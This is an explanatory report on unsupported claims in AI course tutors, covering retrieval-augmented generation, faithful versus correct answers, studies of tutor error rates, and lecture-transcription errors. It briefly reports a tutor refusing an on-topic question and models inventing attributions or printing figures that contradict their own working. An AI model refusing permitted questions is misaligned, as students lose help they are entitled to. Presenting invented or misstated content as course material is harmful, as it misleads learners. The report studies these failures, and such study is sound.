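# Unsupported claims in AI tutors and how their answers are checked against recorded lectures

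## AI tutors, course material and what counts as an unsupported claim

A course-based AI tutor is a chat program that answers students' questions about one course. It usually runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and has access to the course's slides, notes and exercises, and often to transcripts of recorded lectures. *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (O'Regan and Kokaram, 2026) describes a typical tutor, which drew on slides, announcements, code scripts and lecture transcripts from a master's course at Trinity College Dublin. The 43 students on the course sent it 1,889 questions over seven weeks.

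Most students can already ask a general assistant the same questions. Shapiro and Lindemann (2026) built a tutor called CourseChat for the business school at the University of Lethbridge and describe it in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*. The university was already giving students Copilot and Gemini, and many also used ChatGPT. CourseChat was meant to add help that fitted the local courses, their teaching materials and their instructors' expectations.

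That fit is hard to guarantee, because the language model inside the tutor learned from far more than the course. Developers train such models on large amounts of online text, as Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*. Kahl, Löffler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Impact of Advanced LLM Techniques on AI-Lecture Tutors* that every answer draws on both what the model's network learned in training and the text the model receives with the question. The tutor's builders choose that text. They can also change the network by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples from the course, as Kahl and colleagues did with questions and answers about robotics. But fine-tuning adds to the model's general knowledge without replacing it, so the model can still use material from outside the course in its answers.

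Developers can instruct the model to keep to the course material they send it. *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (Bodonhelyi, Thaqi et al., 2025) presents SAM, a tutor for lecture videos. SAM sends the model the lecture transcript, the slides and, separately, the 30 seconds of transcript on either side of the point the student has reached. It instructs the model to answer from this material, decline unrelated questions and admit when it doesn't know rather than make something up. Such instructions influence what the model writes, but they don't remove what it learned in training. A single paragraph of an answer can draw on both the course material and that training, and the student can't tell from the wording which sentence came from which.

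### An invented example

The following case is invented. In a machine learning course, at 12:40 in a recorded lecture, the lecturer says: "If the learning rate is too large, the loss can go up. For this course we start at 0.01." The learning rate is a number that sets how big a step a neural network takes each time it adjusts itself during training, and the loss measures how wrong its outputs are. A student asks the tutor what learning rate to use in the course. The answer contains four claims, a claim being one statement that someone can check on its own:

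- **Too large a learning rate can raise the loss.** The lecturer said this, so the passage supports it.
- **The course starts at 0.1.** The passage contradicts this.
- **Too small a learning rate makes training slow.** This is true, but the passage doesn't mention it.
- **The lecturer recommends the Adam optimiser.** Adam is a real and popular method for adjusting a network during training. The lecturer never brought it up, and the attribution is an invention.

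Suppose too that nothing else in the course's lectures, slides or handouts covers small learning rates or Adam. All four claims read equally well, so a student who missed the lecture could not tell from their tone which ones the course supports.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

The usual way to keep a tutor's answers based on its course is to give the model the relevant course material each time it answers. For one lecture, the builders can send the whole transcript, as SAM does. A full course has more material. The robotics course that Kahl and colleagues worked with had eleven 90-minute lectures, each with around 45 slides. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches the collection first and gives the model only the passages that look relevant. It has five basic steps.

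1. The builders cut the course material into short passages. For a recording, they first transcribe the speech and then divide it into timed segments.
2. Software converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and stores the two together.
3. When a student asks something, the software converts the question into an embedding too and picks out the passages whose embeddings lie closest to it. The Dublin tutor took the ten best.
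4. The software combines the question and those passages into one prompt, normally with an instruction to answer from the passages.
5. The model writes an answer, often with references to the passages, and the student reads it.

Everything hangs on what "closest" means. *Acharya 2.0* (2026), a paper on a Hindi-language tutor, describes embeddings as capturing the semantic relationships between words. In practice, texts on similar subjects end up with similar lists of numbers even when they share few words. A common way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them when one draws each as an arrow from the origin:

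cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows.

In a two-dimensional example, the first number could measure how much a text concerns training a network, and the second how much it concerns the arrangements of this particular course. The student's question about which rate to use touches on both, so it might be (4, 3). The 12:40 passage might be (12, 5), and a passage about where the exam takes place might be (0, 5). The question and the 12:40 passage then have a cosine similarity of (4×12 + 3×5) / (5×13) = 63/65, or about 0.97. The question and the exam passage have a similarity of (4×0 + 3×5) / (5×5) = 0.6, so the search ranks the 12:40 passage first. A value of 1 means that two arrows point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Their length makes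 no difference, so the result would still be 0.97 if the 12:40 passage were (24, 10). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell what each one means, but the arithmetic is the same.

CourseChat's interface separates the relevance of a source from the correctness of an answer because a high relevance score is easy to misread. The score measures how well a passage matches a query, not how likely the explanation is to be right. Shapiro and Lindemann also state plainly that retrieval in general gives builders control over the evidence that reaches the model, but that the model can still misstate that evidence. In the invented example, the search may work perfectly and rank the 12:40 passage first, and the answer can still contain 0.1.

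### Correct and faithful

A claim is correct if it is true of the subject, whatever the lecturer said. It is faithful, or grounded, if the course material supports it. A claim that the course material neither states nor implies is unsupported, even if it is true.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) gives one research team's guidelines for deciding what a source implies. People labeled each sentence of a model's answer against a source article, counting paraphrase and simple inference as support. If the article says a company picks, packs and ships products, it supports the sentence "the company handles fulfillment logistics". A sentence that called Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar was unsupported because the article mentioned Docter but didn't give his post.

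The two tests can come apart in both directions:

| | True of the subject | False of the subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Course material supports it** | Too large a learning rate can raise the loss | A lecturer's slip of the tongue, faithfully repeated |
| **Course material does not support it** | Too small a learning rate makes training slow | The course starts at 0.1; the lecturer recommends Adam |

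The top right cell surprises people most. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a test set for summaries, gives the example of a passage in which water has a smell. The statement that water is odorless is unfaithful to that passage, although everyone knows it is true, and a summary that repeated the passage's mistake would be faithful. Chen and colleagues likewise told their annotators to mark a well-known falsehood as supported if the article backed it. Lecturers misspeak and slides go out of date, and a perfectly faithful tutor passes those errors on to students.

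The two entries at the bottom right are false as claims about the course. Whether 0.1 is a sensible learning rate depends on the network, but whether this course starts at 0.1 can be checked against the recording. Similarly, merely suggesting Adam would have been reasonable advice from outside the lecture, but the entry is false because it says "the lecturer recommends" it.

Researchers generally call all of this hallucination, but the word causes confusion because, as Bao and colleagues point out, some use it for false statements and others for statements that stray from the source. Researchers commonly divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something that cannot be confirmed from the source. The 0.1 claim is intrinsic, and the claims about slow training and Adam are extrinsic. Alansari and Luqman illustrate the extrinsic kind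 with a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be accurate, but the reference answer doesn't contain it. The extrinsic label therefore covers both a helpful fact and a fabricated recommendation, and distinguishing them requires a separate check of whether each is true.

### Why a course needs both

A tutor should be faithful to the course as well as correct, because each course chooses its own symbols, definitions, methods and exam content. For example, some courses count zero among the natural numbers and others don't. A student who learns from a tutor the convention their course doesn't use may lose a mark, even though they have learned nothing false. From the start, Kahl and colleagues required their robotics tutor to give correct answers that related to the content of the lectures and the way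 the lecturer taught it, including by picking up the same examples.

Students preparing for exams can be strict about whether a tutor keeps to the syllabus. Feng, Tian and Zhao (2026), in *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators*, studied a mathematics tutor for pupils facing the Zhongkao, China's entrance exam for senior high school. One pupil lost confidence when the tutor brought the cotangent into a geometry problem. Another rejected a solution by vectors until the tutor redid it with junior-high methods. In a later trial, a third pupil stopped reading on reaching a high-school technique. The pupils doubted that they could use these methods, but none complained that the mathematics was wrong. Their doubt was reasonable, because a method from outside the syllabus can fail to earn credit for working, and a teacher in the study added that notation and layout can affect scores too.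 The samples were small (five people in the usability study, twelve in the trial) and the exam is unusually rigid, so students in a university seminar may not react as strongly.

University evidence points the same way. Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Mathematics Education*, put a tutor on the discussion forum of a first-year calculus course at EPFL in Lausanne, where the instructor reviewed every reply. The instructor deleted 44.7% of the replies, usually because they were technically right but too complicated, or because they answered a different question from the one the student had in mind. The figure therefore doesn't measure unsupported claims, but it shows that a teacher with more than twenty years' experience rejected many answers that a fact-checker would have accepted. Of the 54 students who left written comments, about 30% said they valued the tutor's use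 of the course's own notation, examples and terms.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey with a broader question. The survey asked students what they disliked about their courses' AI tools and how to improve them. In 20.1% of the 1,157 responses, students asked for closer alignment with course content, while in 10.5% they suggested ways to make the answers more accurate. The tools included simulations and role-play exercises as well as tutors, so these figures are only a rough guide to what students want from a tutor.

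### True, but not in the lecture

People disagree about one of the four claims in the example, that a small learning rate slows training. The claim is true, and it is useful to a student choosing a rate. By contrast, nobody defends telling a student that the course starts at 0.1.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, set out the disagreement formally. Their faithfulness criterion flags an answer if the reference text does not support every claim in it. Their factual-correctness criterion flags an answer only if a claim contradicts the reference, or is specific, checkable and untrue. Suppose an answer claims that too large a learning rate can raise the loss and that too small a rate makes training slow. If the reference omits either claim but contradicts neither, the answer fails the faithfulness criterion but passes the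 factual-correctness one, because both claims are true. Valjakka and colleagues argue that the strict criterion is wrong for general-knowledge quizzes, where it penalises correct elaboration, but accept that it is often right for RAG, where answers are meant to come from the given evidence. The looser criterion also assumes that the reference is right, because it counts any contradiction of the reference as an error. That is usually a fair assumption for a lecture, but a tutor that corrected a lecturer's mistake would fail both tests.

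Under the strict reading, one unsupported sentence can also change the label of a whole answer. Chen and colleagues give each answer the label of its worst sentence, which they describe as standard practice. In their worked example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg gets the dates right but mentions over 50,000 casualties, a number that isn't in the source excerpt, so the entire answer is labelled unfaithful. By the same rule, an otherwise faultless answer about learning rates would be labelled unfaithful if it included one true but unsupported sentence about slow training.

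Bao and colleagues tried to account for such cases by adding two classes alongside "unwanted" hallucinations. "Benign" covers additions that the source clearly doesn't support but that a reader would accept or even welcome, and "questionable" covers material on which people might reasonably differ. Even specialists found these classes hard to apply. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators reached 0.748 when only the clear-cut labels counted. Agreement dropped to 0.58 when questionable summaries were a separate category and benign ones were grouped with the faithful. The team had chosen summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so everyday answers should be easier to label, but they would present the same kind of difficulty.

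For a tutor, much of the disagreement is about whether it labels material from outside the lecture. A teacher who hears a classroom assistant add "she didn't cover this today, but too small a rate will make training slow" is unlikely to object. Without the first half of that sentence, the student may look for the point in the recording or assume that it is on the exam. One student in the EPFL survey was confident that the tutor "never produces answers out of nowhere" because it worked from the course website. A student who believes this will attribute any unlabelled statement to the lecturer. But labelled statements are harder to check, because comparing them with the lecture can't show whether they are true, and the checker has to consult another source.

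## How tutors come to say what the course did not, and how often

An unsupported claim can enter an answer at almost any point between the student's question and the finished text, and the fix depends on the cause. For example, better search won't help if the course never covered the question, and adding course material won't stop a model from miscopying a number.

### Where the claims come from

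The simplest cause is a question that the course doesn't cover. Suppose a student in the invented machine learning course asks whether to lower the learning rate as training goes on, and no lecture or handout discusses it. Unless the builders have set a minimum similarity, the search still returns the passages closest to the question, even if none are relevant. The model then receives ten passages about something else and an instruction to answer from them. It should reply that the course doesn't cover the point, but it may explain the practice anyway.

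Search can also miss a passage that is in the lectures. A student who asks "how big should the steps be?" uses none of the lecturer's words, and a transcription error can prevent a match too. If the 12:40 passage ranks eleventh and the tutor sends the model only the top ten, the model doesn't receive the course's value of 0.01 and may offer 0.001, a common default elsewhere. The more cautious reply, "the course doesn't give a value," would also be a false claim about the course.

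Sometimes the search finds the right passage, but the passage answers only part of the question. For example, a student asks which learning rate to start with and why the lecturer chose it. The passage at 12:40 gives the value, 0.01, but no reason. If the tutor gives the value and adds a plausible reason, only the value comes from the lecture, but including it makes the unsupported reason easier to believe.

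The model can use its training to fill gaps in the passages, and it sometimes draws on that training even when there is no gap. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) describes a case from a statistics exam on which GPT-4 gave students feedback. One exercise asked for chi-squared, a measure of how strongly two categories are related. There are two valid ways to calculate it, and the lecturer's model solution used the shorter one. In 14 feedback texts, GPT-4 printed the lecturer's formula but followed it with a correct explanation of the other method.

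A model can also have the right passage and misreport it, for example by changing 0.01 to 0.1 or "can go up" to "goes up". GPT-4 made this kind of mistake in feedback on the same exam. One question used a household's income and whether it had children (1 for yes, 0 for no) to predict its holiday spending. In 30 feedback texts, GPT-4 treated the yes-or-no variable as the number of children. One of these texts doubled the effect because the household had two children. Its working comes to 878.64, but it printed 945.36, the correct total without the doubling, so a student who compared only the final figure with their own would have seen nothing wrong.

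Finally, a mistake can carry over from earlier in the conversation. Chat programs, including SAM, commonly send the previous messages along with each new question, so a wrong answer can affect the next one. Suppose the lecturer starts at 0.01, but the tutor has said that the course starts at 0.1. If the student then asks how many times to divide by ten to reach 0.001, the tutor will say two instead of one, even though its arithmetic is right. On *HalluHard*, a test that uses longer conversations, 3–20% of the models' incorrect references reappeared in later turns. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) found that teaching failures of other kinds rose from 17.7% to 77.8% in long conversations, though its simulated students pushed the tutor towards bad teaching and the figure doesn't include unsupported claims.

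The same answer can have different causes. If a tutor answers 0.001, the search may have returned no useful passage, or it may have returned the right one and the tutor failed to use it. To find out which happened, a reviewer has to check the search results as well as the answer.

### What prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning changed

In 2024, Kahl and colleagues compared the three usual remedies using GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, a smaller model they could train themselves. Both models are long out of date, so the comparison is now mainly useful for showing how each remedy worked. Three students wrote 478 test questions, with reference answers, from two of the robotics lectures.

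The simplest remedy was to tell the model in its prompt that it was a lecture assistant and should answer in the context of the lecture. This alone brought the wording of its answers much closer to that of the reference answers. But such a prompt contains no facts about the course, so the model still needs another source for the content.

Retrieval gave the tutor the three passages closest to the question. Two teaching assistants rated the answers sentence by sentence, without knowing which version of the tutor had written them. They classed a statement as "proven" if the answer backed it with proof or a reference. The share of GPT-3.5's text rated proven rose from zero without retrieval to 90.5% with it. However, the share rated helpful fell from 86% to 67%, and the share rated false rose from zero to 3.5%. With only two raters and 130 question-answer pairs, the small rise in false statements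 may be due to chance. The rise in proven statements is too large for that, and it is easy to explain because retrieval gave the model passages to cite.

Retrieval had more mixed results with Llama 2. The proven share rose from zero to 53%, but the share rated as nonsense also rose, from 0.5% to 16.5%. Material that helps a stronger model can evidently cause a weak one to produce more nonsense.

Kahl and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 2,791 generated questions and answers, leaving out the topics of the two test lectures. The raters classed 65.5% of the model's text as proven, but this figure needs caution because the model answered without retrieval and so had no slides to consult. When asked about the legal moves in planning a robot's path, it cited slide 52 of the ninth lecture, whereas the reference answer cited slides 10 to 12 of the tenth. Fine-tuning taught the model to write slide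 references, but is unlikely to have taught it what was on the slides of a lecture whose topics were left out of training.

Adding retrieval to the fine-tuned model lowered the share of helpful answers from 58.5% to 36.5%. In one sample from late in training, the model printed instructions from its own prompt instead of an answer. Kahl and colleagues suspect that the model had adapted too closely to training examples that contained no retrieved passages.

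A later experiment supports their caution about fine-tuning. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model reached up to 80% accuracy on questions similar to its training data, but recalled none of the newly introduced entities with uncommon names. About 40% of its answers also added information, true or false, from its original training. This suggests that fine-tuning is a poor way to give a tutor facts that exist only in one course, such as a starting value or an exam rule.

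### Right in general, wrong for the lecture

Of these studies, the review of SAM's answers comes closest to examining a tutor that works from a recorded lecture. In the main trial, 42 people watched a 28-minute introduction to neural networks and could ask the 2024 version of GPT-4o questions. Two machine learning experts reviewed the answers and initially agreed on 96.0% of them. After discussion, they judged 242 of the 248 answers (97.6%) factually correct.

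Bodonhelyi and colleagues print all six failures, and most contain no false statement. One participant asked what indices were, meaning the small numbers attached to the network's weights and biases in the lecture. The tutor explained how row and column indices work in any matrix, then said that a bias might have two indices, one for the layer and one for the neuron. The experts called the answer correct in itself but misleading for this lecture, because such terms sometimes have only a layer index. Another participant probably wanted to know how to calculate a hidden layer's dimensions but got advice on choosing them. In a third case, the tutor refused to answer a question about the network's output and told the participant to focus on the lecture material, although the question was about that material.

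The label "factually correct" is slightly misleading, because the experts also marked down true answers that didn't fit the lecture. They judged whole answers and didn't report whether the lecture supported each claim. For example, the answer about hidden layers recommended several techniques for choosing a size, including trying powers of two. In their note, the experts objected that the answer was based on a misreading of the question, but they didn't say whether the lecturer had mentioned any of those techniques. The remaining 2.4% is therefore not a rate of unsupported claims, which could have been much higher.

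The conditions were also favourable. SAM had the full transcript of one short lecture, so it could not miss a passage because of a failed search. Introductory neural networks are a standard topic, so what a model learned in training will usually match what the lecturer says. A course with its own notation, or with figures found nowhere else, would be a harder test.

None of the participants pointed out an error to the tutor. Most were new to the subject, and most of the six answers were true, so a beginner had few errors to catch.

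### Errors students notice and errors they don't

Herklotz and colleagues had GPT-4 write feedback on a mock statistics exam of 38 exercises, which 70 students took at LMU Munich in January 2024. The model, a June 2023 version, received each exercise with the lecturer's solution, the scoring guidelines and the student's answer. Even with this material, 167 of its 2,389 feedback texts (6.99%) contained at least one error.

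One researcher, who also grades the real exam, read every text and flagged anything that might mislead or confuse a first-semester student. A second researcher checked only the flagged texts, which removes false alarms but can't catch errors the first reader missed.

The error rate varied a lot. About 11% of the feedback on wrong answers contained an error, against 2.6% of the feedback on right ones, so feedback was least reliable for the students who most needed help. The feedback on thirteen exercises contained no errors, while two exercises accounted for 64 of the 167 errors. On the worst exercise, GPT-4 used a table from earlier in the exam instead of the new one, and almost half the students who got feedback received a false correction.

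Outright invention was rare, with fewer than five cases. One exercise had a table of dog and cat ownership, but GPT-4's feedback also mentioned birds and fishes. Another student's feedback included congratulations for coordinating with the disability support services, which had nothing to do with the exam.

Herklotz and colleagues divide the errors by their likely effect on students. Some are easy to spot, such as a mistranslated word or the rejection, in ten texts, of "0.3021 euros" because the model solution had "30 cents". These mainly cause frustration, though they might mislead a student who was already unsure. The more worrying errors are wrong explanations in fluent, confident prose. Six texts implied that Spearman's correlation works only for continuous measurements, when it is also valid for ranked data, and a student still learning the difference has no reason to doubt this.

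By that standard, the birds and fishes are probably among the less harmful errors, since anyone looking at the table can see that they don't belong. But the researchers based the division on their own judgement and didn't test which errors students caught. In the end-of-course survey, 93% of respondents rated the feedback as useful.

### Newer models

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old by 2026 standards, so their error rates aren't a good guide to those of current models. The newer results come from tests on other kinds of documents, but those tests measure the same basic skill of answering from supplied text.

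In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run. Software generated the documents from a database, so every question had a known answer and the software could score the models without a human or AI judge. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a document left out, so any specific answer was invented. An AI tutor is in the same situation when a student asks about something the course doesn't cover.

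When given 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of such questions. (Tokens are words or pieces of words, and 32,000 of them is very roughly the length of two 90-minute lecture transcripts.) Most of the leading models invented answers to 5–7%, and the median model to about 25%. These were each model's best results across several settings.

Models generally invented answers more often when given longer documents. At 128,000 tokens the lowest rate was 3.19%, and at 200,000 none of the 11 models that Roig could test stayed below 10%. GLM 4.6 went from 7% at the shortest length to almost 70% at the longest. When a tutor's search misses passages, the obvious remedy is to send the model more of the course. This makes it less likely that the right passage is left out, but it may also make the model more likely to invent an answer when no such passage exists.

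Roig also found that finding facts and not inventing them are separate abilities. Llama 3.1 70B answered about 90% of questions correctly when a single document contained the answer, but it invented answers to 53% of the questions whose answers weren't in the documents. A tutor tested only on questions that its lectures cover could therefore score well and still be unreliable on other questions.

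The study left out the closed models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) had some of them (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet) label medical text with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of clinical terms. Without retrieval, between 10.89% and 19.34% of the codes they wrote didn't exist. With retrieval, they invented almost none, and Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet invented only one each.

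That is strong evidence for retrieval, but the task suits retrieval unusually well. The model can copy a code exactly from the retrieved entry, while a tutor has to reword a lecturer's explanation and may change its meaning. The measure also checks only whether a code exists, not whether it is the right one for the text.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Comparing GPT-4o's error rates across evaluations can be misleading. In the SAM review, 2.4% of its answers failed, while the leaderboard in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists a hallucination rate of 15.85% for a November 2024 version. FaithJudge uses a language model to judge whether a text, usually a summary, is faithful to its source. The SAM experts checked whether an answer was true and fitted the lecture, so they could pass a true addition that FaithJudge might fail. The tasks and judges also differed, and it is unclear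 how much each difference contributes to the gap.

| Study | Model | What it counted | Standard and judge | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodonhelyi and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2024 | Answers | True and suited to the lecture; two experts | 2.4% |
| Herklotz and colleagues | GPT-4, version of June 2023 | Feedback texts | Not misleading for a beginner; two of the researchers | 7.0% |
| *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* | GPT-4o, November 2024 | Mostly summaries | Faithful to the source; a language model | 15.85% |
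| Roig | 35 open-weight models, 2026 study | Answers to questions the documents can't answer | No invented answer; software | About 25% (median) |
| *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* | Claude Sonnet without retrieval, 2026 study | Medical codes | The code exists; the dictionary | 19.34% or 52.50% |

The last row gives two rates for Claude Sonnet on the same task. Of all the codes it wrote, 19.34% were invented, but the rate is 52.50% when each distinct code is counted once. The second rate is higher because the model repeated real codes more often than invented ones.

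Counting answers instead of claims has a similar effect. Suppose a tutor gives ten answers of five claims each, and four of the answers contain one unsupported claim each. Then 8% of the tutor's claims are unsupported, and 40% of its answers contain an unsupported claim. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first will think the tutor much more reliable than a reader who sees only the second.

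*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the FaithJudge paper, reports that both specially trained detectors and general language models still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. A hallucination rate measured by an automatic judge therefore depends partly on what the judge misses or wrongly flags.

The hallucination rate also depends on which questions are chosen. In the test set that Chen and colleagues built, 35% of the answers contain hallucinations, but the team deliberately selected difficult cases. They kept questions on which one model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer, because they expected more hallucinations there. The 35% figure is useful for testing detectors, but it doesn't indicate how often a student would encounter an unsupported claim.

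Medical education research has the same difficulty. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, reviewed 21 sources, only five of them empirical, and concluded that differing definitions make it hard to compare studies or estimate how common hallucinations are. Comparisons within a single study are safer because the questions, the judge and the standard stay the same. Roig's finding that invention increases with document length and the effect of retrieval on invented medical codes both come from such comparisons.

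## Turning a lecture into timestamped evidence

The documents in Roig's tests were already text, but a recorded lecture is sound and pictures. Software has to turn it into evidence segments, which are stretches of the lecture stored with their start and end times and the text or images that belong to them. In the invented machine learning course, one segment might run from 12:40 to 12:50 and hold the lecturer's two sentences about the learning rate, with an image of the slide on screen at the time.

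To build these segments, the tutor's developers transcribe the recording, clean the transcript, divide it, add what was on the slides or board, and store each segment with its timestamps. Each step can introduce a mistake before any student asks a question.

### Misheard terms and numbers

Stan is an assistant for a thermodynamics course at the University of Delaware. Its builders, Furst and Venkateshwaran (*Stan*, 2026), took recordings of 39 class sessions from Kaltura, the university's lecture-capture system, and transcribed them with Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. Running on a single graphics card, Whisper transcribed 35.7 hours of audio in under 45 minutes. It outputs short segments, roughly a sentence each, with start and end times.

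In the first attempt at transcription, Whisper got some of the course's technical terms wrong. It consistently wrote "GASB" for "fugacity", a central concept in the course, and turned the Antoine equation into the "Anaconda equation". Furst and Venkateshwaran then gave Whisper a prompt containing the main technical terms, which makes it more likely to choose those words. With the prompt, Whisper transcribed "fugacity" correctly but still garbled some other names.

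Kaltura also produces automatic transcripts. Across six lectures, its word counts differed from Whisper's by no more than 1%, and "entropy" appeared 329 times in Kaltura's transcripts and 331 times in Whisper's. But in an earlier lecture, Kaltura garbled phrases that Whisper got right, writing "the next logro" for "the next module" and "keeping your torch" for "keeping your quarks". Both systems turned "Helmholtz" into "compulse". Furst and Venkateshwaran inferred the intended words from context and had no human transcript to compare with, so their examples show the kinds of errors but not how often they occur.

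Kaltura gives each word a confidence score. The garbled words in these examples scored between 0.32 and 0.67, and correctly recognised technical terms scored at least 0.88, so a developer could flag doubtful words for the lecturer to check. But the plain-text export omits both the scores and the timestamps, so a tutor built on it could not link to a moment in the lecture.

*Do Slides Help?* (Sinhamahapatra and Niehues, 2025) measured speech recognition errors in ten conference talks on computational linguistics. The word error rate is the number of words the recogniser replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number actually spoken. An older version of Whisper had an error rate of 8.8% on one half of the talks and 13.5% on the other. It missed or miswrote 24.6% of the specialised terms in the first half and 45.7% in the second, so the words most likely to be wrong are also those a student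 is most likely to ask about. Results for ordinary university lectures also vary a lot. According to *From Speech to Subtitles* (2025), an earlier comparison on English and German lectures only partly confirmed the quality that vendors promised.

*VoiceCodeBench* (2026) points out that a readable transcript may lose an exact value, and that the word error rate alone won't reveal it. The passage at 12:40 has 22 words when read aloud and ends with the learning rate, "zero point zero one". If the recogniser drops the second "zero", the word error rate is only 1/22, or about 4.5%, but the learning rate in the transcript is ten times too large.

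### Text that nobody spoke

Whisper can also write sentences when nobody is talking. It produces text with a language model guided by the sound, and when the sound contains little useful information, the model tends to produce familiar phrases from its training. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper on 301,317 sound files without speech and got words from 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of these invented outputs, which suggests that Whisper learned them from online videos.

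Other tests found even higher rates. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) found that the large-v3 version produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of quiet room noise. The rate is 100% if a lone full stop counts as output, which helps explain why published figures differ so much. Larger models don't always invent less text. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), large-v3 invented text for 95.2% of one set of city sounds, compared with 67.0% for the small version, although the small version did worse on some other sets.

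None of these figures measures the share of a lecture transcript that Whisper invented, because the researchers chose audio without speech. Zolkepli's results for meetings recorded with distant microphones, where 2.94% of clips produced invented text, are probably closer to a lecture hall. That count covers only long repetitions and words written where a voice detector found no speech, so it misses inventions in the middle of real speech. Zolkepli also cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which found whole invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of more than 13,000 transcriptions from a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. The rate was higher for speakers who paused for longer, and lecturers also pause while writing on the board or waiting for an answer.

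Furst and Venkateshwaran, who built Stan, found this failure in their own recordings. In their first transcript of one lecture, Whisper had written "Elizabeth." 37 times in a row, covering 50.5 seconds. Repetitions like this made up 6.4% of that lecture's segments, and their timestamps were also fabricated, with each repeat lasting exactly one second. Furst and Venkateshwaran then changed Whisper's settings to discourage repetition and kept only the first segment in any run of three or more identical ones. Across the whole semester, they had to remove only 0.02% of segments. The filter removes only repeats, however, so a single invented sentence would pass through it.

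A more general remedy is voice activity detection, which finds the stretches of a recording that contain speech and discards the rest before transcription. When Barański and colleagues added noise to speech recordings, a good detector reduced the share of files with detectable inventions from 21.3% to 0.2%. Builders can also filter the transcript afterwards. *Mitigating AI Risks in Computing Education via LLM-Driven Lecture Video Curation* (Tang, Vassar and Renzella, 2026) describes a tool for a C programming course in Sydney that discards any line to which Whisper assigns a no-speech score above 0.6.

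Cleaning the audio can remove the lecturer's words along with the noise. *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026) tested software that keeps only the audio it attributes to the teacher. Whisper then added and replaced fewer words, but it missed more because the software had muted some of the teacher's speech. On the German recordings, the two effects cancelled out, and the error rate was about 36% with or without the software. A tutor can't easily detect a deleted sentence, so it may tell a student that the course doesn't cover a point the lecturer made.

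### Where to cut

Dimitrova (2025) reports in *Evaluating and Training a Conversational QA System for Lecture Videos* that English lecture transcripts in one collection at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology average 11,703 words. A link to a whole transcript of that length would be of little use, so builders divide it into segments. Shorter segments make links more precise but are more likely to split an explanation.

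The simplest method is to divide the lecture into windows of fixed length. *CourseTimeQA* (Kovalev and Kumar, 2025) uses 20-second windows that start every 10 seconds, so a 50-minute (3,000-second) lecture gives (3,000 − 20)/10 + 1 = 299 windows. Because neighbouring windows share 10 seconds, any remark of up to 10 seconds fits inside at least one of them. A 45-second derivation is too long for any window, so the search may return its conclusion without its assumptions. Starting the windows further apart makes the index smaller, but Kovalev and Kumar found that it also made the timings less accurate.

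For one of the three models they tested, Tang and colleagues divided the transcript into segments of 12 lines, about 45 seconds of speech, with four lines shared between neighboring segments. A new segment starts roughly every 30 seconds, so a 50-minute lecture has about 100. Most short explanations fit within one segment, but a link to the start of a segment could leave the student waiting more than half a minute for the relevant sentence. The Sydney tool avoids this by giving every line its own label, such as "B2" for the third line of the second lecture. The model returns a range of labels, so the search can use longer passages while the link opens at a particular line. Making the segments even longer was one of the changes that made results markedly worse.

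Another option is to divide the lecture by slide. *CourseBlueprint* (Islam, Manik and Wang, 2026) does this for a biomedical imaging course with 23 lectures and 1,116 slides. Each slide has one record, which contains about 80 words of transcript on average, or roughly half a minute of speech. This keeps the lecturer's words with the picture they explain. However, a slide shown for eight minutes produces an eight-minute segment, and an argument that spans three slides is split into three records with no overlap.

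CourseBlueprint's records contain the lecture number, slide number, transcript and slide image, but the paper lists no start or end times. The system generates new teaching videos, so it doesn't have to link to specific moments in the old ones. A tutor could use the same index to show a student the right slide, but its builders would have to add the time each slide appeared for it to open the recording at the right second.

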